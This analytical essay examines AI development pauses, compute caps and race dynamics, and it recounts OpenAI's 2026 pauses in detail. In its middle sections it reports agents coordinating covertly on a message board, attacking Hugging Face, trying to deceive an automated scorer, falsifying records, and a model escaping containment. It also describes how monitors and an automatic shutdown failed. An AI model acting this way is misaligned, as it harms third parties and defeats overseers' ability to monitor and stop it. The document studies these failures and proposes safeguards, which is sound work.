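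The delay grows with the distance to the milestone. In this example, each doubling takes about 1.2 months longer than it would without the wait. A capability only one doubling away arrives 1.2 months late, which is less than the wait itself, while a capability four doublings away arrives 4.7 months late. In the table, likewise, a 14-day wait delays the nearest milestone, full automation of AI research, by about 14 days and the most distant, superintelligence, by 37. Gould and Bostock got larger numbers than Lifland for the same wait mainly because they measured the delay to a more distant milestone.

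Longer waits have diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day one but causes only 3.4 times the delay. As progress slows, a model of a given age is closer to the newest one, so each extra day of waiting adds a little less delay. For the delay in the example to reach a full year, researchers would have to use 6-month-old models. *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a 9-month wait, which would add nearly 17 months by the same equation.

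Häggström used a simpler calculation to show how little a 14-day wait would achieve. If six more generations of Claude were each held back for 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days. Häggström meant this as a generous estimate, since it assumes that progress stops during the waits. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, and the total delay is less than half as long.

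*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule under which developers could also keep training the new model's weights throughout the wait.

The two-month example overstates how much using an older model slows research, because research speed also depends on people and chips, which a waiting period doesn't affect. Gould and Bostock conclude that even with the longer waits, Amodei's current proposals would not buy the extra year or two hoped for in the September essay. Lifland thinks that even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years.

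### Why six weeks without pretraining may cost only days

The pretraining delay sets back only one input to progress, and only once. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods account for four-fifths of a company's progress and larger training runs for the remaining fifth. If its training runs stop growing for 42 days while everything else continues, the company loses about 8 days of progress.

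The company can then recover most of those 8 days, because chips keep arriving during the pause. The AI Futures simulation, as adapted in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), assumes that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year. At that rate, a company has about 13 per cent more computing power after six weeks. The training run that starts in January can therefore be larger than the one planned for November, and it can use every improvement researchers have found in between. The company cannot recover the help its researchers would have had from getting the new model six weeks earlier.

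How much a pause in training delays progress thus depends on how much of that progress comes from better methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress. These methods include better model designs, data and training techniques, which yield a more capable model from the same computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan can see figures that outsiders can only estimate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high.

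If developers can advance the frontier without enormous training runs, most of the work can continue during a pause in the largest runs. Researchers can still test new designs on small models, produce or filter training data, and improve models the company has already pretrained by applying more reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that the standard measure of pretraining, called loss, does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore report no progress in pretraining while its models became much better at research.

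Even so, algorithmic progress needs a great deal of computing power. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why: researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

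labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. If a company halves its research compute but keeps its labour the same, progress slows to 73 per cent of its former speed. If it halves both, progress slows to 50 per cent.

The formula helps explain why a compute cap would buy much more time than a pretraining delay. The company in Dean and Larsen's example uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15 per cent would slow progress to about 51 per cent of its former speed, even if labour stayed the same. Labour would fall too, because AIs doing capabilities research use computing power that would count towards the cap. At half speed, a year's research takes two years, which roughly matches the delay that Dean and Larsen estimate.

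By the same formula, moving staff may matter more than the pretraining delay. If the 100 or so employees Anthropic reassigned did a tenth of all its research labour, including the work done by AI, moving them would slow progress by about 6 per cent. Over a year, the company would lose about three weeks of progress. The true share could be much smaller, especially if AI already does much of the work. The effect would also last only as long as the employees stayed in their new jobs.

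A pause in large training runs may slow progress more than the simulation implies. In ronbodkin's version of this argument, researchers test ideas at small scale and then run the best one at large scale, where only part of the improvement carries over. Without large runs, they cannot learn which improvements survive. This hardly matters in a six-week pause, since they can work through a backlog of small experiments, but after a year they might be building on many ideas that fail at full size. A long pause in pretraining could therefore delay progress much more per week than a short one. It could also leave an overhang of untested improvements to release at once when training resumed.

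Amodei's description of the six weeks as very substantial is easier to defend if it refers to a single product. If the later start carries through to release, customers get the next model about six weeks late, and in a race this close some of them may choose a competitor's instead. The security team also gains the full six weeks, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet. But if the simulation is roughly right, the delay sets back Anthropic's research and the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic can tolerate the delay because it loses little research time, but for the same reason the delay does little to slow AI.

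### How far to trust the numbers

The agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock is weak evidence that either is right, because they used the same simulation. The AI Futures Project itself warns that only some of the simulation's settings rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". It is especially unsure how skill at AI research relates to skill at everything else, and this uncertainty affects the estimates for white-collar work and superintelligence more than the one for AI research.

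The simulation also failed a test shortly before Lifland used it. In its November assessment, METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, which had about doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of this happening by November. In response, they kept the simulation but selected the runs that matched METR's estimate. This makes the results fit recent events, but does not show which of the original assumptions was wrong.

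METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the high end is right, AI research could be fully automated within months, leaving little time for a waiting period that began in January to take effect.

Changing one assumption can move the forecast by more than a year. ronbodkin divided research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether an improvement in a small experiment will hold at large scale, which AI can learn fairly easily because the large run provides a clear answer. The second is judging whether a better test score reflects something useful in the real world, which is harder to learn because it is harder to measure. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, AI matches top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, this happens in February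 2029. An error of 20 months in the date does not mean an equal error in the estimated delay, but it is far larger than a delay of a few days or weeks.

The most important disagreement for someone choosing between a waiting period and a compute cap is about what drives progress. Tadepalli argues that METR attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, because additional chips also sped up progress. Anthropic had good reason to buy those chips for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. After accounting for the chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If this is correct, withholding the newest AI model from researchers buys less time than Lifland estimated, and restricting research compute becomes the better tool.

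*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further, modeling algorithmic progress as dependent only on the computing power available for experiments. If computing power for experiments and for training both grow half as fast, so does the length of task that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, because it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Taken literally, the assumption would also mean that a waiting period gains no time, since better AI assistants would not speed up research.

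The case for a compute cap therefore depends much less on the choice of estimation model than the case for a waiting period does. elifland and romeo (2026) reached a similar view within the AI Futures Project in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rating caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, whereas most of the benefit of a waiting period comes later, once AI does more of the research and a slightly older model is a greater handicap. Setting politics aside, they would use both.

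## Using the time to repair what went wrong: OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

A two-week pause may set AI research back by only a few days, but it can be long enough to fix a specific fault. OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026 to make such fixes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and strengthened its safeguards. When another model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, OpenAI stopped a wider range of work and resumed on 1 October.

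### An earlier repair that lasted less than a day

OpenAI had already made one repair before the break-in, and it failed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the events. In May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service, and some gained access to the internet. One team noticed signs of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down, and the security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance.

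OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. On 8 July, the day it finished the rebuild, the agents set up a new message board, and within days they were attacking Hugging Face. The security team had repaired the service without finding out why the agents were misusing it or testing whether they would misuse it again.

The company handled a smaller problem better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. Researchers turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. OpenAI restored limited access for staff only after making these changes.

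### The August pause

An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the break-in, and the company began stopping the tests that were still running. It warned about Astra on 7 August. OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Altman gave a broader reason in an interview quoted by thezvi, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

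"Pause" covered several stops, which OpenAI set out on 18 August. Each had its own condition for resuming.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | What would end the stop |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | A check of each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks of work on security and monitoring |
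| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Evidence from smaller runs that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked |
| Astra and cybersecurity workloads below the new security standard | A move to more secure environments, with safety research first |

Smaller training runs and tests, other research, and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

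OpenAI isolated risky workloads more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployment and the largest training runs and had not covered the tests behind the break-in. The new rules required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, they required it for all tool use. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the work.

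The remaining repairs concerned the models' behaviour. Many of the agents had been working on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI therefore began rewarding models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It also began training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

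OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure in dollars or weeks. It did estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. If a company had to use that much extra computing power for all its research, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would slow by about 8 per cent with labour unchanged. Over a year, the company would lose about four weeks of progress, more than it would lose in a complete two-week stop. The actual loss is probably smaller, because monitoring applies to only part of the research, but it continues after the pause ends.

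### What outsiders checked

The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the break-in. OpenAI also invited in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In six days on the premises, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

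Their findings support part of OpenAI's diagnosis. Agents with impossible tasks had looked for a general way to deceive the automated scorer, and that search led to the attack. The investigators also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records evaluated. A monitor that relies on such records could miss misbehaviour.

The investigators did not assess OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs, which were outside their scope, and they did not see the company's own report before publication. Separately, METR and Redwood researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it existed up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

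### The September pause

On 20 September an internal research model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have prevented it. An alert followed within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

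OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. It covered training, testing and any use of the company's most capable models with tools. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models carried on as usual, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

OpenAI blocked the escape route at two independent layers, as 吴 (2026) reported in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. The company abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training. Before resuming its other work, it intended to validate the fixes and do more adversarial testing, in which people or AI systems try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI publicly said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that OpenAI alone would judge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

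While work was stopped, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work will not cause serious harm. OpenAI described full safety cases as a long-term aim and was still working on a framework for them. Three days after proposing the standard, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

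OpenAI described the new defences on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built offline environments for training and testing, and had used its strongest models to attack them. Those models found further weaknesses, including ways to reach the internet and to communicate between tasks that should have been separate, which shows that the tests were demanding enough to find real faults. Finding nothing would have been weaker evidence of safety, because a different attacker might still have succeeded.

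### Was the August pause too narrow?

News reports connected the September pause with agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, but those incidents dated from the summer, and some or all of them may have happened before the August repairs took effect. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. That number is a poor measure of whether the repairs worked, because it may reflect a thorough search of old records. The escape of 20 September is better evidence, because it happened a month after OpenAI had described the repairs.

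The best argument that the August pause was too narrow is that the part that drew the most attention, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, applied only to models intended for release. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was for internal use only, and so was the research model that escaped in September. OpenAI had not ignored the danger, since it had locked away the July model and restricted other research workloads.

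The isolation work was also incomplete. In August, OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that a single breach would not give a model unauthorised internet access. In September, a model reached the internet through a single gap. Either the controls had not yet been applied to that environment or they did not work as designed. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, which provided the kind of backup it had described in August.

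It is less clear that the August pause was too short. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to attack the environment that later failed. OpenAI tested its research environments during that pause, but the tests either missed the gap in that environment or did not cover it. The September pause was shorter, since the restart came only 11 days after the escape.

Detection, however, had clearly improved. In July, the alert that exposed the attack came 11 days after the agents' new message board appeared and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. In September, the alert took 15 minutes. OpenAI had estimated that its new monitoring would have warned staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate favored the monitors because the company had improved them using what it learned from the same incident. The September escape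 was a fairer test, and the monitors passed it, though one success does not show how many other escapes they miss.

OpenAI also stopped more work in September over what it called a less severe incident. This suggests the company had become more willing to act, though it was also under more public pressure by then.

The weakest repair was the one meant to ensure that staff halted a run after an alert. The August rule for the most serious alerts required staff to halt a run within about half an hour unless they could show that the alarm was false. If the rule applied here, they were about two hours late. A drill in August could have exposed both the slow response and the faulty automatic shutdown before a model escaped.

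A critic writing in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* worried that the repairs only treated the symptoms of misalignment, and that OpenAI was confusing this with reducing the misalignment itself. The September escape lends this criticism some support because, according to 北京商报, the model attempted it even though training had already penalised that kind of escape. But containment is valuable even when training fails, and a company can strengthen it in weeks, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to make such models reliably stay within their instructions.

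The August pause therefore probably improved safety, even though it did not prevent another escape. Without the new monitoring, the September run might have continued for days. It is harder to judge how the pause affected the arrival of new capabilities. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra before the September pause, so the model whose development it had slowed in August still reached the public within weeks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* reported that OpenAI's safety assessment described a significant increase in cyber capability alongside stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote that assessment itself, so it is not conclusive evidence of whether the repairs were sufficient.

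### Deciding when the repairs are done

A pause that ends on a fixed date can expire before the repairs are complete. "When we are confident" is no better as a condition, because a company losing time to its rivals has a strong reason to become confident quickly. A more reliable plan lists the repairs before work resumes, gives each one a test it can fail, and lets someone outside the company examine the results. For OpenAI in August, such a list might have looked like this:

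| Repair | Test | What an outside examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seal off training environments | Human and AI attackers try to get out, using an agreed amount of time and computing power | Permission to attack the environments |
| Detect misbehaviour | Staff plant examples that the monitors' developers have not seen, including some with falsified records | The missed cases as well as the successes |
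| Stop a dangerous run | An unannounced drill measures the time from alert to shutdown | Direct access to the run's logs |
| Make models stay within their permissions | Researchers set impossible tasks and count how often the model breaks the rules | Freedom to write new tasks |
| Find earlier incidents | Staff search old records for similar behaviour | Samples of the original records |

OpenAI has already built part of the test of whether a model stays within its permissions. After the break-in, it measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during the same kind of cybersecurity test. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Developers could use such protections more often in internal work, but not everywhere, because some tests remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

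Searching old records can also take a lot of work. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. Two affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. A developer that addresses only the incident it already knows about may restart while the same fault remains elsewhere.

An outside examiner would make the decision to restart more credible, but might also make companies less willing to pause or disclose an incident. Wijk and colleagues worried that their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The records were too long for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Confirming a full list of repairs would take a larger team and a right of access that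 the company could not withdraw if it disliked the findings.

Developers would also need to agree on what counts as passing. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Until companies adopt such standards, each can choose an easier test than its rivals and still say its repairs are complete.

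## Checking who fills the gap when one developer slows

The most common objection to slowing down alone is that rivals carry on, so a careful developer loses its lead to a less careful one and then drops some of its own precautions to catch up. Governments make the same argument about countries. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at a public event on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank.

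Some evidence suggests that the developers next in line are less careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the figures are specific enough for others to check.

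### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the objection into mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
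- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) it values a rival's success no more than a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

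Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, and both know these numbers. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.9 minus 0.8, or 0.1. The follower can beat that by setting its safety just below 0.5, which gives it almost a 50 per cent chance of a success worth 1, or almost 0.5 on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth only 0.5, or 0.4 on average. The follower therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own in response.

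This stops when the leader's safety falls to 0.6. To win, the follower would then have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and it can expect a payoff of 0.3 from letting the leader finish. The leader therefore wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The paper does not model pauses, but the same rule shows why people fear them. If the leader pauses and its lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the safety level it can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent.

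Teams may know less than this. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*). If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Both are again capped at 1. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
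|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

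The paper's surprising result is that teams are safest when they have no information, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. AI companies in 2026 are nearest to the right-hand column, since outsiders score each new model within days of its release. Armstrong and colleagues did not conclude that secrecy is always best, because it can also stop teams from trusting one another enough to reach an agreement.

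### Which assumptions carry the result

The percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows the value of µ or *e* for real companies. The direction of the result depends on a few assumptions, most importantly that the race has a finish. A developer that falls behind can catch up later unless the first team to finish wins everything. Mateusz, who wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that AI would give any country such a decisive advantage over a rival as strong as China. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not impose its will. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI competition has no finish line. Anthropic wants the United States to build a larger lead, but its policy paper also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a point after which one side has won.

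The model also assumes that precautions always slow development. Often they do, but OpenAI lost weeks of work in August and September 2026 because its containment had been too weak. Safety practices can also attract staff. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He says this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is one chief executive's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for staff.

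In the model, each team's capability is independent of the others', so a leader that slows down does not affect how fast its followers move. This is a poor description of AI, and the inaccuracy matters most when deciding how long a pause can safely last.

### Google, Anthropic and ChatGPT in 2022

The usual example of restraint going wrong is the release of ChatGPT. In January 2020, Google's researchers described a capable chatbot, Meena, and said they were not releasing a public demo while they worked on safety and bias. Google presented a stronger model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and by August 2022 was letting small groups try it in a restricted app. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

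The others then sped up. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later, so both companies had released products within 16 weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In April, Bloomberg reported that a Google manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority.

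The launches and their dates are well documented, but the motives are harder to establish. Google gave safety as a reason in 2020, but in December 2022 its executives also told staff that a company of its size ran more reputational risk than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Anthropic gave no public reason in 2022. In March 2023, a few days before it launched Claude, it first explained that it had put safety research ahead of deployment and said that the gap between Claude and other public models had since narrowed. Amodei later added that the company had wanted to avoid setting off a race, and in November 2026 wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. These are the company's own accounts, and they are flattering. There is little doubt that it had a working assistant early, because it published a paper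 about training one in April 2022.

The restraint had little effect on capabilities. Neither company stopped research, and Google kept publishing its results. The model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, three months before ChatGPT came out. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, the public would have had a good chatbot a few months sooner, and the rush that followed ChatGPT would probably have started sooner too. On that reading, the restraint worked for a few months, until OpenAI, which did not share it, released ChatGPT.

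It is harder to show that the restraint backfired. Bard looks like the rushed attempt to catch up that critics of pauses predict, and Google might have been calmer with a product already on the market. But the rush was a response to ChatGPT's popularity, and a Google launch in 2021 could have set off the same rush a year earlier. The restraint clearly changed who went first. Contrary to the race model, going first did not settle the competition. Four years later, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on one widely used index.

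### How long the leads are

The risk of a pause depends on the lead, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. StanislavKrym quoted Amodei's estimate that American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese companies by more than 6 to 12 months.

For the American companies, this fits what happened with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released a model with similar skill at cyberattacks 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the companies' scores were also close in December on the index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62.

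The best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 47 points and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis had revised the tests in late October, adding real software projects, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers could not have seen beforehand. 祁 thinks the new tests show a difference that the old ones did not.

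Other measures put the Chinese gap anywhere from three months to nine:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how long models with freely downloadable weights take to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.
- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had been as short as 4 months and as long as 14.
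- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured one model, Kimi K3, on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which then gave 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K3 matched the best American models at some kinds of programming but trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in difficult mathematics. Percentage gaps are even less useful for planning a pause. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart, but nobody can tell from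 that figure how many months it would take to close the gap.

Nearly all these figures also measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A developer that plans to stop needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the current frontier, which can be much longer. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The projected wait was roughly twice as long as the backward-looking gap because Chinese models were improving more slowly on the Epoch index.

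Public scores also leave out unreleased models. A leader that doesn't release its best model looks closer to its followers than it is, and scaling01 suspected that this accounted for much of Kimi K3's apparent success. Followers may also hold models back, but they have less to withhold because they have fewer chips.

### What a pause does to a lead

If a leader stops all progress while its followers continue at their usual speed, each month of the pause shortens the lead by a month. The table starts from a two-month lead over the nearest American rival, in line with the Mythos Preview case, and from three estimates of the lead over Chinese developers: Raschka's 93 days, Epoch AI's average of 7 months, and the 12 months at the top of Amodei's range.

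| Lead before the pause | After 6 weeks | After 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, over an American rival | 0.6 months ahead | 4 months behind | 22 months behind |
| 93 days, over Chinese developers | 1.7 months ahead | 2.9 months behind | 20.9 months behind |
| 7 months, over Chinese developers | 5.6 months ahead | 1 month ahead | 17 months behind |
| 12 months, over Chinese developers | 10.6 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months behind |

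A single American company can delay the frontier only by its lead over its nearest rival, shown in the top row. If it stops for six months, the rival passes it after two and the frontier moves again, so the company falls behind for the other four months without delaying the frontier any further. The lead over China becomes the limit only if all the leading American companies slow down together.

A six-week delay would not use up the whole lead in any row of the table. Anthropic's delay reduced its lead by less than the table suggests, because its research continued. A complete six-week stop would have used up most of its lead over OpenAI.

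A two-year slowdown is too long in every row. Amodei accepted a limit of this kind in September. Berkowitz reported that, in his first essay on pacing, Amodei warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead. He also hoped there for an extra year or two. On these figures, one year is possible only at the top of Amodei's range, and two years would need an agreement with China or a longer lead. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

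### How much followers depend on the leader

The table assumes that Chinese developers would keep improving at the same speed if American ones stopped. Lifland and colleagues dispute this in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States.

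Followers can learn some things from a leader without doing the research themselves. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, on which today's language models are based, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Rivals can also learn from a product when its developer keeps the method secret. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had speculated that this would help, and o1 showed that it did, so competitors knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

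Theft is harder to measure, because a successful thief may leave no trace. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach of a major AI company and consider American companies' defences inadequate against skilled state hackers. They also concede that some technologies leak slowly. The United States and its allies have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because building them takes factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. AI depends on chips too, so a Chinese developer with all of an American company's ideas could still be behind.

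Distillation has left the most evidence. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier through large-scale distillation, loopholes in American chip controls and their own talent. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Campaigns of this size show that the companies thought distillation was worth a lot of effort, but not how much it improved their models.

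scaling01 looked for the effect of distillation by comparing rates of progress. Since sometime between August and October 2025, Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips and less data. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is easier than leading, or that the index relies on well-known tests that developers can train for directly. scaling01 also picked the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which exaggerates the trend, and concluded only that distillation explained some of the progress.

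祁 gives more of the credit to Chinese engineers, who made up for scarce computing power with better designs and more efficient training. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes borrowing in the other direction too, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. This weakens the view that China only follows, though a product built on a Chinese model does not necessarily help anyone advance the frontier.

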